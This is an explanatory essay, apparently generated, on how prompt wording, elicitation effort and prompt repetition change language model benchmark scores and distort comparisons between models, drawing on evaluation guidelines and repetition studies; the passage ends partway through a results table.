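# Prompt Tricks and Benchmark Validity: How to Elicit and Compare Language Model Capabilities Fairly

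## How a prompt enters a benchmark score

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside testers publish tables that rank models by these scores. Someone has to decide how to present each question to the model. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions, any solved examples, and the question itself. The same model can get a different score on the same questions if the prompt changes.

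Prompt tricks are changes of wording that people make to raise a score without changing the task. For instance, they repeat the question, stress that the answer is very important, or put a few solved examples first. A trick can raise one model's score but not another's, which makes it harder to tell which model is better. Following one question through a test shows how this happens.

### From question to score

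The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, is a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from grade-school tests. In one, an astronomer sees a planet spin faster after a meteorite hits it, and the model has to pick the most likely effect: lower density, longer years, shorter days or stronger gravity. The dataset includes the question, the four options and the correct answer, which is shorter days, but it doesn't specify how to prompt a model with them.

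That wording comes from the prompt template, the fixed text into which the testing software inserts each question. Inspect Evals is a public collection of ready-made benchmarks. The template on its *ARC* page opens with an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question and to reply with only the word ANSWER, a colon and a letter. The question about the planet and its four answer choices come next.

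Different evaluators can write quite different prompts for the same question. *Prompt Formats*, a documentation page for the widely used testing tool lm-evaluation-harness, shows one question about the capital of France in four layouts. The plainest has the question, four lettered cities and the word "Answer:". Another omits the list of cities. A third keeps the list and asks for a closing sentence that contains the chosen letter, and the last asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer, without the list. Users can also change the label before the question, replace the letters with numerals, or alter the line breaks between the parts.

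Many testers add a system instruction, a message before the question that sets the model's general role, such as telling it to be a helpful assistant. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has one component that fits the question into the template and another that puts the system instruction in front. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that the software can then wrap the finished text in the model's own conversation format, with the special markers the model expects. Two models given "the same prompt" may therefore receive slightly different text.

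The model then either writes a reply or writes nothing, in which case the software reads the probability the model gives to each option and takes the highest. Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the probability method as the standard for models early in training, which could not always answer in a clean format. Written replies have been standard for finished models since about 2024, and they are closer to how people use the models. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, so a model may get the planet right on one run and wrong on the next.

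Before the software can score a written reply, it has to extract the answer, usually by searching for a fixed pattern. If the model writes two sentences about angular momentum and ends with "ANSWER: C", the software has to pull out the C. This step can go wrong, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the extraction rule as part of the benchmark's definition. The remaining steps are routine, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* lists them in order: compare each answer with the key, combine repeated runs of a question into one score, and combine the scores for all questions into a single number. For ARC, that number is the share of questions the model got right.

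The prompt can affect the score in two ways. It can change what the model works out, as when an instruction to reason leads it to an answer it would otherwise have missed. It can also change the format of the reply, which affects whether the scoring software finds the answer. A model that correctly explains in a paragraph why the days get shorter may still get zero from a strict extraction rule. The average score alone isn't enough to separate the two effects. Evaluators often write prompts mainly to control format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, used its own system prompt to keep multiple-choice and short answers in a form that software could mark, except where a benchmark's original paper already specified one.

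Even simple tests have no agreed prompt wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four public code libraries present GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. All four produce a "GPQA Diamond score", but only two tell the model to think step by step. One library varies its system instruction by model, using a single line for some, a long text for certain Claude models, and none for reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning without being told to. The default temperatures range from zero to one.

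### What the score is evidence of

People usually quote a benchmark score to make a claim about a capability, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability cannot be measured directly, as height can, so a test can only provide evidence of it. The quality of that evidence is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, warn that extra demands in a task can undermine construct validity. If a test of reasoning also requires an awkward output format, a low score may reflect trouble with the format.

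From here on, capability means what a model can do under stated conditions, not what it did in one test. The conditions matter because a model may solve a problem with a calculator but fail without one. Recent attempts to define capability precisely agree that one result is not enough evidence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. On that view, a single failure needs an explanation, since an ambiguous question or a misread answer may have caused it.

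*The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or similar methods can draw out of a model, from absent ones, which need further training. Drawing out a capability is called elicitation, and it covers everything people do after training to get a model to show what it can do, from wording prompts to providing tools. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples well beyond wording, such as giving the model internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute calls this work part science and part craft. If writing the planet question twice raises a model's score, the model could probably already work out the answer, because the repetition adds no physics. This inference is weaker for solved examples, which may contain information the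 model lacked.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the wording of the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Replacing "Question:" with "Q:" changes only the wording. Removing the list of cities also changes the task, because the model must now recall Paris instead of recognising it, so a lower score would not be evidence of sensitivity to wording.

Sensitivity concerns one model at a time, but comparing models also involves confounds and interactions. A confound is a factor that differs along with the models being compared, so that people mistake its effect for a difference between the models. If two pupils sit the same exam and only one saw a worked solution on the board beforehand, the solution is a confound, and the teacher cannot tell how much of the gap in marks comes from the pupils. An interaction is the extent to which a prompt's effect differs from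 model to model. In the exam example, there would be an interaction if both pupils saw the solution but one learned more from it.

### Two invented models and one trick

Two imaginary models, A and B, score 70 and 68 with a plain prompt. Someone then discovers a trick, such as writing every question twice. The table gives the scores for each combination of prompts, first if the trick adds 5 points to both models and then if it adds 2 points to A and 9 to B.

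| Prompt for A | Prompt for B | If the trick adds 5 to both | If it adds 2 to A and 9 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | A 70, B 68 | A 70, B 68 |
| trick | trick | A 75, B 73 | A 72, B 77 |
| plain | trick | A 70, B 73 | A 70, B 77 |
| trick | plain | A 75, B 68 | A 72, B 68 |

If the trick adds 5 points to both models' scores, A leads by two points whether both models get the trick or neither does. The ranking stays the same, but the trick still matters to a reader who cares about the scores themselves. Suppose a company has promised extra safety checks for any model that scores above 72. Both models score above 72 with the trick, and neither does without it.

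If the trick adds 2 to A and 9 to B, the order reverses, and it reverses although the tester treated both models exactly alike. A leads by two with the plain prompt and B leads by five with the trick. It is tempting to ask which of these is the real order, but there may be no such thing apart from some purpose for which one of the prompts is the right one. An honest summary would be that A does better with plain prompts and B does better with doubled ones. (The invented scores contain no random error. Real scores do, and it takes repeated runs and some statistics to tell an interaction from luck.)

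If each developer tests its own model and only B's developer uses the trick, B's published score is 77 and A's is 70. That seven-point lead is larger than B would have if both models got the same prompt, whichever prompt that was, and readers can't tell where it came from if neither company publishes its prompts. B can come out ahead even if the trick doesn't help it more than A. If the trick adds 5 points to either model's score, B rises from 68 to 73 and beats A's 70 without the trick, although A would win any test in which both models got the same prompt.

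If a prompt changes every model's score by the same amount, the comparison between models stays valid. The comparison is distorted when models get different prompts (a confound) or when the same prompt affects some models more than others (an interaction). Giving every model the same prompt removes the confound but not the interaction, because someone still has to choose the prompt, and in the last column of the table that choice determines which model scores highest.

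Published tables often compare scores from different test set-ups. Google's *Model Evaluation*, which gives 2026 results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes the scores of other firms' models from those firms' own reports unless it states otherwise. Neighbouring columns therefore contain scores obtained with prompts chosen by different companies, though this does not show that any particular score is misleading. The practice is fairly common, and Google discloses it. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, instead uses consistent prompts and settings for all models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

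### Why developers tune prompts, and who relies on the result

Much prompt tuning just stops models from losing marks over formatting. Lambert reproduces the prompt that he and his colleagues used to test Tülu 3, an openly released model from 2024, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The prompt specifies the exact phrase with which the model must end its reply, gives the question, and then repeats the instruction with the word REMEMBER in capitals. The repetition and emphasis are evidently meant to produce a letter that software can find. Marks lost to an unexpected closing phrase don't reflect the model's knowledge of history or chemistry, so developers rewrite the prompt until the marks come back. Developers also use these scores to guide training and choose which version to release, so a formatting error could mislead them.

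Developers tune prompts for their own models first. According to Lambert, each laboratory adapts its tests to its own needs, with custom prompts for the benchmarks it cares about and formats it does not disclose. A developer also wants a good score on release day and has little reason to put the same effort into a competitor's model. The third row of the table can result without bad faith, just because one team was more diligent than the other.

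How much harm this does depends on what the reader wants from the score. Fourrier (2025), in *Panorama of LM evaluations*, notes that model builders look for the best training method, while users look for the best model for some purpose and for a way to tell trust from hype. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. If a purchaser picks B for its score of 77 but their staff type plain questions, they have bought a model that scores 68 with plain prompts when another that scores 70 was available.

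For researchers, the damage is slower. Bean and colleagues observe that benchmarks help determine which improvements count as useful and where the field goes next. A team that wrongly credits B's lead to B's training method may spend months copying that method.

Safety assessors mostly worry about the opposite mistake, understating what a model can do. They want to know what it could do in the hands of a skilled or malicious user, and such a user will try the trick. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about the harness, the software around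 a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, turn limits and answer handling. Using the same harness for every model makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, but it can understate a model's capability if the harness lacks something that model needs. If the test in the example measured skill at breaking into computers, an assessor who reported 68 for model B would have understated that skill by nine points, even though 68 is the right figure for the purchaser whose staff type plain questions.

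## Deciding what the comparison should show

The purchaser and the safety assessor needed different scores for the same model, 68 and 77, and neither was a mistake. An evaluator therefore has to decide what a comparison is for before choosing prompts.

Most comparisons support one of three claims. The first is about a model's ceiling, which is the best score it can reach within a stated elicitation budget. This budget covers the prompts tried and the labelled examples, computing and staff time used to get a good score from that model. The second is about ordinary use, or how well the model does with the prompts its users write. The third is about standing, or which of several models does better under the same conditions.

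### One test, three sets of prompts

Suppose a test consists of 500 short programs, each with one security flaw, and the model has to name the line that contains it.

An assessor who worries about hackers wants to know the most each model can do. She tries dozens of prompts on each one, including lists of common flaws and instructions to trace the program line by line, and keeps whatever works best. The winning prompts may be long, strange and different for every model, which is acceptable because a determined hacker would also use whatever worked best. Her result shows only what the model did with that much effort, and someone with a bigger budget might get more out of it.

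A software firm choosing an assistant for its programmers wants to know how well each one works in ordinary use. The programmers paste in some code and type "is this safe?" or "anything wrong here", so the evaluator should collect a sample of such messages, combine them unedited with the test programs, and average the scores.

A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produced a better model than the old one needs to test both models under the same conditions. He chooses one or more prompts before he sees any scores, then gives both models the same prompts and the same limit on reply length. The prompts needn't be the best ones for either model, but his conclusion holds only for similar conditions.

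It is easy to pass off one claim as another. A ceiling score in a sales brochure reads like a promise about ordinary use.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. It calls for identical scoring rules for every model in all cases, since otherwise the difference between two scores may come from the marking. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings, however, depends on what the evaluators are trying to learn.

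### The case for trying hard

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyber attacks and criminal misuse, so it mostly wants to know the most a model can do. It argues that weak elicitation can lead an assessor to wrongly conclude that a model falls below a risk threshold. It also admits that current elicitation methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, which makes it hard to build on earlier work. A team at the institute spent two months standardising its experiments and wrote a checklist.

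According to the checklist, researchers should include a baseline, the score from a simple set-up, so that they can measure gains against it. They should also decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. A pilot is an inexpensive way to find problems, such as software cutting off long replies, before paying for the full run.

It also tells researchers to avoid data leakage, which here means letting the final test questions influence the choice of prompt. Someone who tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. The International Network refers readers to the institute's protocol for details and suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore by hand with two to five questions, refine their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. These shares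 are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. The guidance calls mixing the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These reports also help outsiders interpret scores. A best score of 80 is stronger evidence of a model's limit after three hundred prompts than after three, and outsiders can't tell how many prompts were tried without a record of the failures.

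The protocol also covers what the institute calls egregious failures. For example, a model might never open the file it has to inspect because the harness gave it the wrong file name. A zero from such a run is no evidence about the model's skill, so the researcher fixes the problem and reruns the test. In a comparison, however, a tester who closely reads and repairs one model's failures but leaves a rival's alone has given the two models different tests. The checklist also includes making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help.

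Much of this still relies on practitioners' judgment. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, published elicitation guidelines that sorted failures by how easily further work could fix them. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet confirmed by experiment that the different types of failure behaved as it expected. The AI Security Institute likewise treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as norms that will change.

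The institute also uses elicitation to imitate attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. The most a model can do therefore depends on who is using it. A well-funded criminal group could probably get more out of it than a teenager using a chat window, so an assessor should state which kind of attacker the score represents.

### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

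To support its case, the institute writes that research indicates elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The figure almost certainly comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), since Epoch AI's summary page for that paper gives the same range.

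Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods for improving a model after its initial training. Five points may be a bigger achievement on one benchmark than on another, so they used a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an improvement, such as a better prompt, and training a model to reach that score without the improvement would take an estimated compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

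OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion did without them. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the examples were worth more than a 26-fold increase in compute. On two other benchmarks, they were worth about a twofold increase. With Google's PaLM model, asking for a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer, was worth about a ninefold increase on two sets of mathematics problems. The gains were smaller when the paper repeated the estimate with more recent models.

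The range of five to twenty comes from a review of five categories of improvement, so it is not a rule about prompts. The categories were prompting, tools, software that organises the model's work, methods for choosing between several answers, and extra training on special data. The range does not set limits either, since most of the methods came out above five and some above twenty, but on certain tasks the gain was close to nothing. Davidson and colleagues took their results from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and they warn that those researchers may have picked benchmarks that favoured their methods. They add that Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which inflates the estimate for chain of thought.

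The prompting results also come from an earlier generation of models. Reasoning models now write a chain of thought without being asked, so their scores with a plain prompt already include some of the performance that testers had to draw out of PaLM. The figure shows that a tester in 2023 who tried one plain prompt could miss a great deal, but it doesn't show how much a tester would miss today.

### Four reasons a score can rise

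A ceiling depends on finding prompts that raise the score, but a higher score doesn't always mean that a model has shown more ability. Take a set of arithmetic problems such as this one: how long does a pump that moves 15 litres a minute need to fill a 12-gallon tank? Imagine that a model gets 60 per cent right with a plain prompt, and that each of four added sentences, used alone, raises the score to 70:

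- "One US gallon is 3.785 litres."
- "Read the question carefully."
- "Write out every step before you answer."
- "Reply with a number and nothing else."

These identical gains could have four different causes. The sentence about gallons supplies information. The advice to read carefully and the doubled question about the planet add no facts and probably draw out an ability the model already had. The request for steps lets the model do more computation, and the instruction about the reply may change only what the grader accepts.

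The grader is the easiest thing to check because doing so requires no new runs. A researcher can mark the saved replies to both prompts again, by hand or with a more forgiving rule. If the replies to the plain prompt now score 70 as well, the model could do the arithmetic all along, and the added sentence only made its answers easier to find. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update because the test could not handle a superficial change in how the model laid out its code.

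One way to test whether added text gives the model information is to change the question and keep the text the same. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The right answer is no evidence that the model can add, because it would also output 57 for 23 + 35. The sentence about gallons gives the model less help, since the model still has to do the calculation. Here the evaluator can compare problems that involve only litres with problems that require the conversion. If the sentence raises scores only on the second kind, it helped by supplying the fact. The evaluator can also ask the model separately how many litres are in a gallon. If the model knows, the sentence was only a reminder. If it doesn't, the higher score shows only that the model can solve such problems when given the conversion rate.

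To test whether the added sentence helps only by making the model do more computation, the evaluator has to equalise computation between the two prompts. A model does some computation for every word it writes, so a prompt that produces longer replies also increases computation. With a reasoning model, the evaluator can keep the plain prompt and raise the effort setting until the replies are about as long as those with the added sentence. With other models, the evaluator can collect several replies to the plain prompt, until the total amount of text is similar, and take the most common answer. If the gap in scores closes, the wording mattered only as a way to get more computation. That is still a real gain for anyone willing to pay for the extra computation, but the report should give the amount of computation next to the score.

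Extra computation can turn failure into success even when the prompt stays the same. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation many times before it produces a word. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

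If a gain survives all of these checks, the most likely remaining explanation is that the new wording let the model use an ability it already had. Positive evidence strengthens that conclusion, and the model's probabilities sometimes provide it. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. One method showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and it often produced better results. A model can therefore fail a question about grammar even though the relevant information is in its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) also makes this point. The check requires access to those probabilities, so it works best with openly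 released models.

Real prompts often combine several of these effects. A few worked examples can supply facts, show the required format and encourage longer replies. The checks then show how much of the gain comes from each effect. If re-marking the old replies recovers six of the ten points, only four remain to be explained.

### Hidden ability or weakness?

Suppose that those four points survive every check. Researchers disagree about whether they belong in an account of what the model can do.

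Some researchers think the gain reveals a latent ability. They borrow a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nervousness. Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply the distinction mostly in one direction, doubting a model's successes but treating its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. In one comparison they discuss, people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

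Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as a background condition, like lighting. Their imaginary expert, Kevin, doesn't lose his ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries when someone dims the lights. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when "trying". Success with just any prompt isn't enough for them, because the prompt that dictates 57 would then count. The success also must not be a coincidence.

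The opposing view is that needing the trick is itself a weakness. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that prompt sensitivity is a fundamental dimension of capability and should be reported, not averaged away as noise. The study tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less between versions, and a straight line accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation. This fits the idea that doing well and coping with different wordings go together, but the pattern is across instructions, so it is not direct evidence that better models are less sensitive. Part of it may also be arithmetic, since an instruction that nearly always gets full marks has little room to vary. The more practical argument for this view is that users who don't know the trick get the lower score, and those who do had to spend time finding it.

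The latent-ability view can be used to excuse any failure, as a dispute about analogies illustrates. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, propose counting an obstacle as external if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. This rule helps, but people can still disagree about whether keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy or only something this puzzle requires.

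Much of the disagreement goes away once the evaluator states what the comparison is meant to show. If it is meant to show the most a model can do, the four points count. If it is meant to show performance in ordinary use, they count only to the extent that users would write such prompts. The dispute remains when the claim is about how models rank, because the evaluator then has to decide whether handling clumsy wording is part of the ability being compared. I expect a buyer would include it and a researcher studying arithmetic would leave it out.

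Both camps can accept that failure under one prompt does not prove that a capability is absent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a psychological test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Failure is weak evidence of absence after two prompts and much stronger evidence after a long, well-documented search for a prompt that works, though it is still not proof.

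### How clearly benchmarks define what they test

More data alone could not settle the argument about counting, because the answer depended on what "reasoning by analogy" includes. Benchmarks often leave the scope of such terms open, and Bean and colleagues examined how often this happens in their 2025 review of construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then checked these by hand, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

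| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Treats that ability as a combination of several others | 61.2% |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Asks for a structured format, such as JSON, in at least some answers | 21.1% |
| Presents evidence for its own construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

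Even where definitions existed, 47.8 per cent were contested. When a benchmark combines several abilities and a prompt helps with only one, the total score rises without showing which ability improved. With exact matching and strict answer formats, a prompt can also raise scores solely because the grader accepts more of the answers. And because statistical tests are so rare, some published differences between models may be due to chance.

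The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it did not measure how much these weaknesses changed a model's score.

Among other things, the review recommends that benchmark designers measure format skills separately, check the software that extracts answers, and include reworded versions of questions. It applies this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems whose creators wanted to test informal reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would make calculator support part of the benchmark, for instance by letting a model submit an expression such as 12 × 3.785 / 15 for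 the scoring software to calculate. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly would then get the same score whether or not the tester had thought to provide a calculator.

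## Repeating the question

Writing the question about the planet twice can change a model's answer because of the order in which language models process text.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines that list over many layers of calculation. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so later parts of the prompt cannot change the numbers for an earlier token.

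Suppose a tester puts the four answer options before the question. When the model processes "shorter days", it has already processed "lower density" and "longer years", but nothing about a planet, a meteorite or spin. The numbers it computes for "shorter days" can therefore reflect little more than that this is a phrase about time in a list. When the model reaches "spin faster" in the question, it can use the options, but it can't go back and update the numbers for them. At the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer, the model can use the whole prompt, but it has to match the question to the options in this last step, having processed the options without it.

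If the tester pastes in the whole prompt again, the second "shorter days" comes after the first copy of the question. The numbers the model computes for that phrase can then reflect the fact that the planet spins faster, so the model does much of the work of matching options to the question before it reaches the end of the prompt. When the question comes before the options, the model can use it to process them with a single copy, so a second copy adds less.

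### What a bad layout costs

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much a related layout lowers scores. They gave 21 small models, with half a billion to nine billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. The models averaged 69.3 per cent when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 per cent when it came after them, with the wording unchanged.

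The evidence favors causal attention over two other explanations. Five solved examples with the passage last raised scores by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with that layout from training probably doesn't explain the gap. Losing the options by the end of the passage is also an unlikely cause, because the models could reproduce them at least as well as in the better layout. In older BERT-type models, where attention runs in both directions, the gap was just 0.02 points. When Ok and Lee deleted the passage from the prompts that had it last, scores hardly changed, so the models had been making very little use of it.

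They also interfered with attention directly. When they put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, the average fell from 69.3 to 42.5. That is well below the 54.5 scored with the passage last, so the block probably disrupted more than the options' access to the passage. The opposite experiment, which put the passage last and repeated only the options after it, is more convincing. It raised the score from 54.5 to 62.8, closing a little over half of the gap. Asking for written reasoning also roughly halved the gap, as one would expect, since the reasoning follows both the passage and the options and can draw on both.

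Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the right answer was option A but only 9.9 when it was option D. This difference fits the explanation less well, because D can't draw on a later passage either. Ok and Lee attribute the smaller drop to D being closer to the passage.

### Forty-seven wins and no losses

Repeating the options fixes a problem with one kind of prompt, but any prompt can be repeated in full. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) is the main test of full repetition. In February and March 2025, these Google researchers tested seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks: three multiple-choice tests (ARC, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and two tasks of their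 own. They ran each multiple-choice test both with the question first and with the options first, which made ten set-ups and 70 comparisons across the seven models. In each comparison, they asked the model not to reason and compared one copy of the prompt with two.

Repetition won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. A win or loss means that McNemar's test, which compares two prompts on the same questions, gave a p-value below 0.1. This threshold is lenient. If the two prompts were equally good, luck would still produce a significant result in at most about one comparison in ten, or about seven of the 70. Roughly half of those would be losses, so luck can't explain 47 wins and no losses.

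The choice of tasks matters more. Leviathan and colleagues designed two tasks specifically to show the usefulness of repetition. In NameIndex, the model gets a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. In MiddleMatch, it gets a list of 40 names or numbers, with many repeats, and must find the one directly between two others. In both tasks, the whole list comes before any information about what to look for. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33 to 97.33 per cent on NameIndex, but a gain that large is unlikely on an ordinary benchmark.

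The paper's totals still allow a rough check on the ordinary cases. The two special tasks account for 14 of the 70 comparisons, and the options-first layout, where repetition should help most because of causal attention, accounts for another 21. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it must also have won at least 12 of the 35 comparisons that used standard benchmarks in their usual layout. The gains there were smaller. *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, a set of university course notes, gives approximate figures for OpenBookQA. It reports that with the options first, scores rose for all seven models, typically from around 80 to 90 per cent. With the question first, only three models improved significantly, for example from 92 to 95 per cent.

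Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt helps regardless of its content, by replacing the second copy with full stops of the same length. This did not improve scores. Repetition did not make replies longer, which rules out the possibility that the second copy helped by prompting the models to write out more reasoning.

When the researchers told the models to think step by step, most of the benefit disappeared. Repeating the question helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. They had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating parts of the question, which already gives the model a second copy. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured such copying in seven newer models on long mathematics problems. Even with the shortest prompts, of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0 and 43.7 per cent of the reasoning matched the prompt,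 counted in runs of three. These figures show that models copy from the prompt, but not that this copying makes repeating the question redundant.

### Repeating only the question

A year before the Google paper, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no reliable benefit from repetition. It tested two of the same models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, and three smaller ones on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. The crucial difference is that it repeated only the question, three or five times, and not the passage that contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 58 per cent on one dataset with one copy of the question, 58 with three and 59 with five. The largest gain was six points, for a small Llama model answering from memory without the passage, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

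Causal attention explains part of this. The standard prompt put the passage before the question, so the model could already use the whole passage when processing the question. Adding more copies of the question after the passage gave the model extra tokens but couldn't change how it processed the passage. However, Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage, which let the model use the question when processing the passage, and this didn't help either.

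Apparently a model can often find an answer in a passage that it processed before seeing the question. A list of 50 names may be harder because the answer depends on a name's position, and nothing in the list suggests that positions will matter. One of the datasets also left little room for improvement, since GPT-4o-mini got 99 per cent with a single copy. With 500 questions, the study can't rule out a gain of a point or two, but it is good evidence against a large gain from repeating a short question that already comes last.

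### Ten copies and no written working

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, studied a stricter condition, in which a model must answer a mathematics problem immediately. He instructed the model to reply with just the number, with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning", and gave ten solved examples before the real problem. For Claude models, he wrote the word "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so that the number had to come next. For other models, he put it at the end of the prompt.

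He made two datasets. One has 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The other has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. He avoided several better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent on them without reasoning and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers.

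In the repetition test, the prompt contains the problem several times, with labels such as "Problem (repeat 2)". On the competition problems, five copies raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2 to 51.2 per cent. On the full arithmetic set, it scored 46.2 per cent with one copy, 55.1 with two, 58.5 with three and 59.9 with five, then stayed at about 60 up to 40 copies.

Greenblatt also replaced the extra copies with filler tokens, text that has nothing to do with the problem. Usually the filler was a count upwards from 1, placed after the problem. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems to 51.0 per cent, almost exactly as much as five copies did. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about equally well.

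The filler prompt includes a sentence explaining that the numbers will give the model "extra space to process the problem". A reader of the post pointed out that this sentence might be the cause of the gain, since it could signal that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested several versions with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. With the original explanation and the filler, the model scored 51.1 per cent. It scored 50.4 when he removed the explanation and 51.1 when he called the numbers distractors. When he kept the explanation but left out the filler, it scored 45.8, close to its 45.2 with the plain prompt. For this model, the gain therefore came from the filler tokens themselves. He didn't run these checks on repeated problems, so they don't directly rule out an effect of wording such as "repeat 2".

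### How the gap between two models can change

Greenblatt compared many models on the arithmetic problems with one copy of each problem, ten copies, and filler that counted to 100. His scores are consistent with testing on the smaller set of 600 problems that he used in some experiments.

| Model | One copy | Ten copies | One copy and filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
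| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
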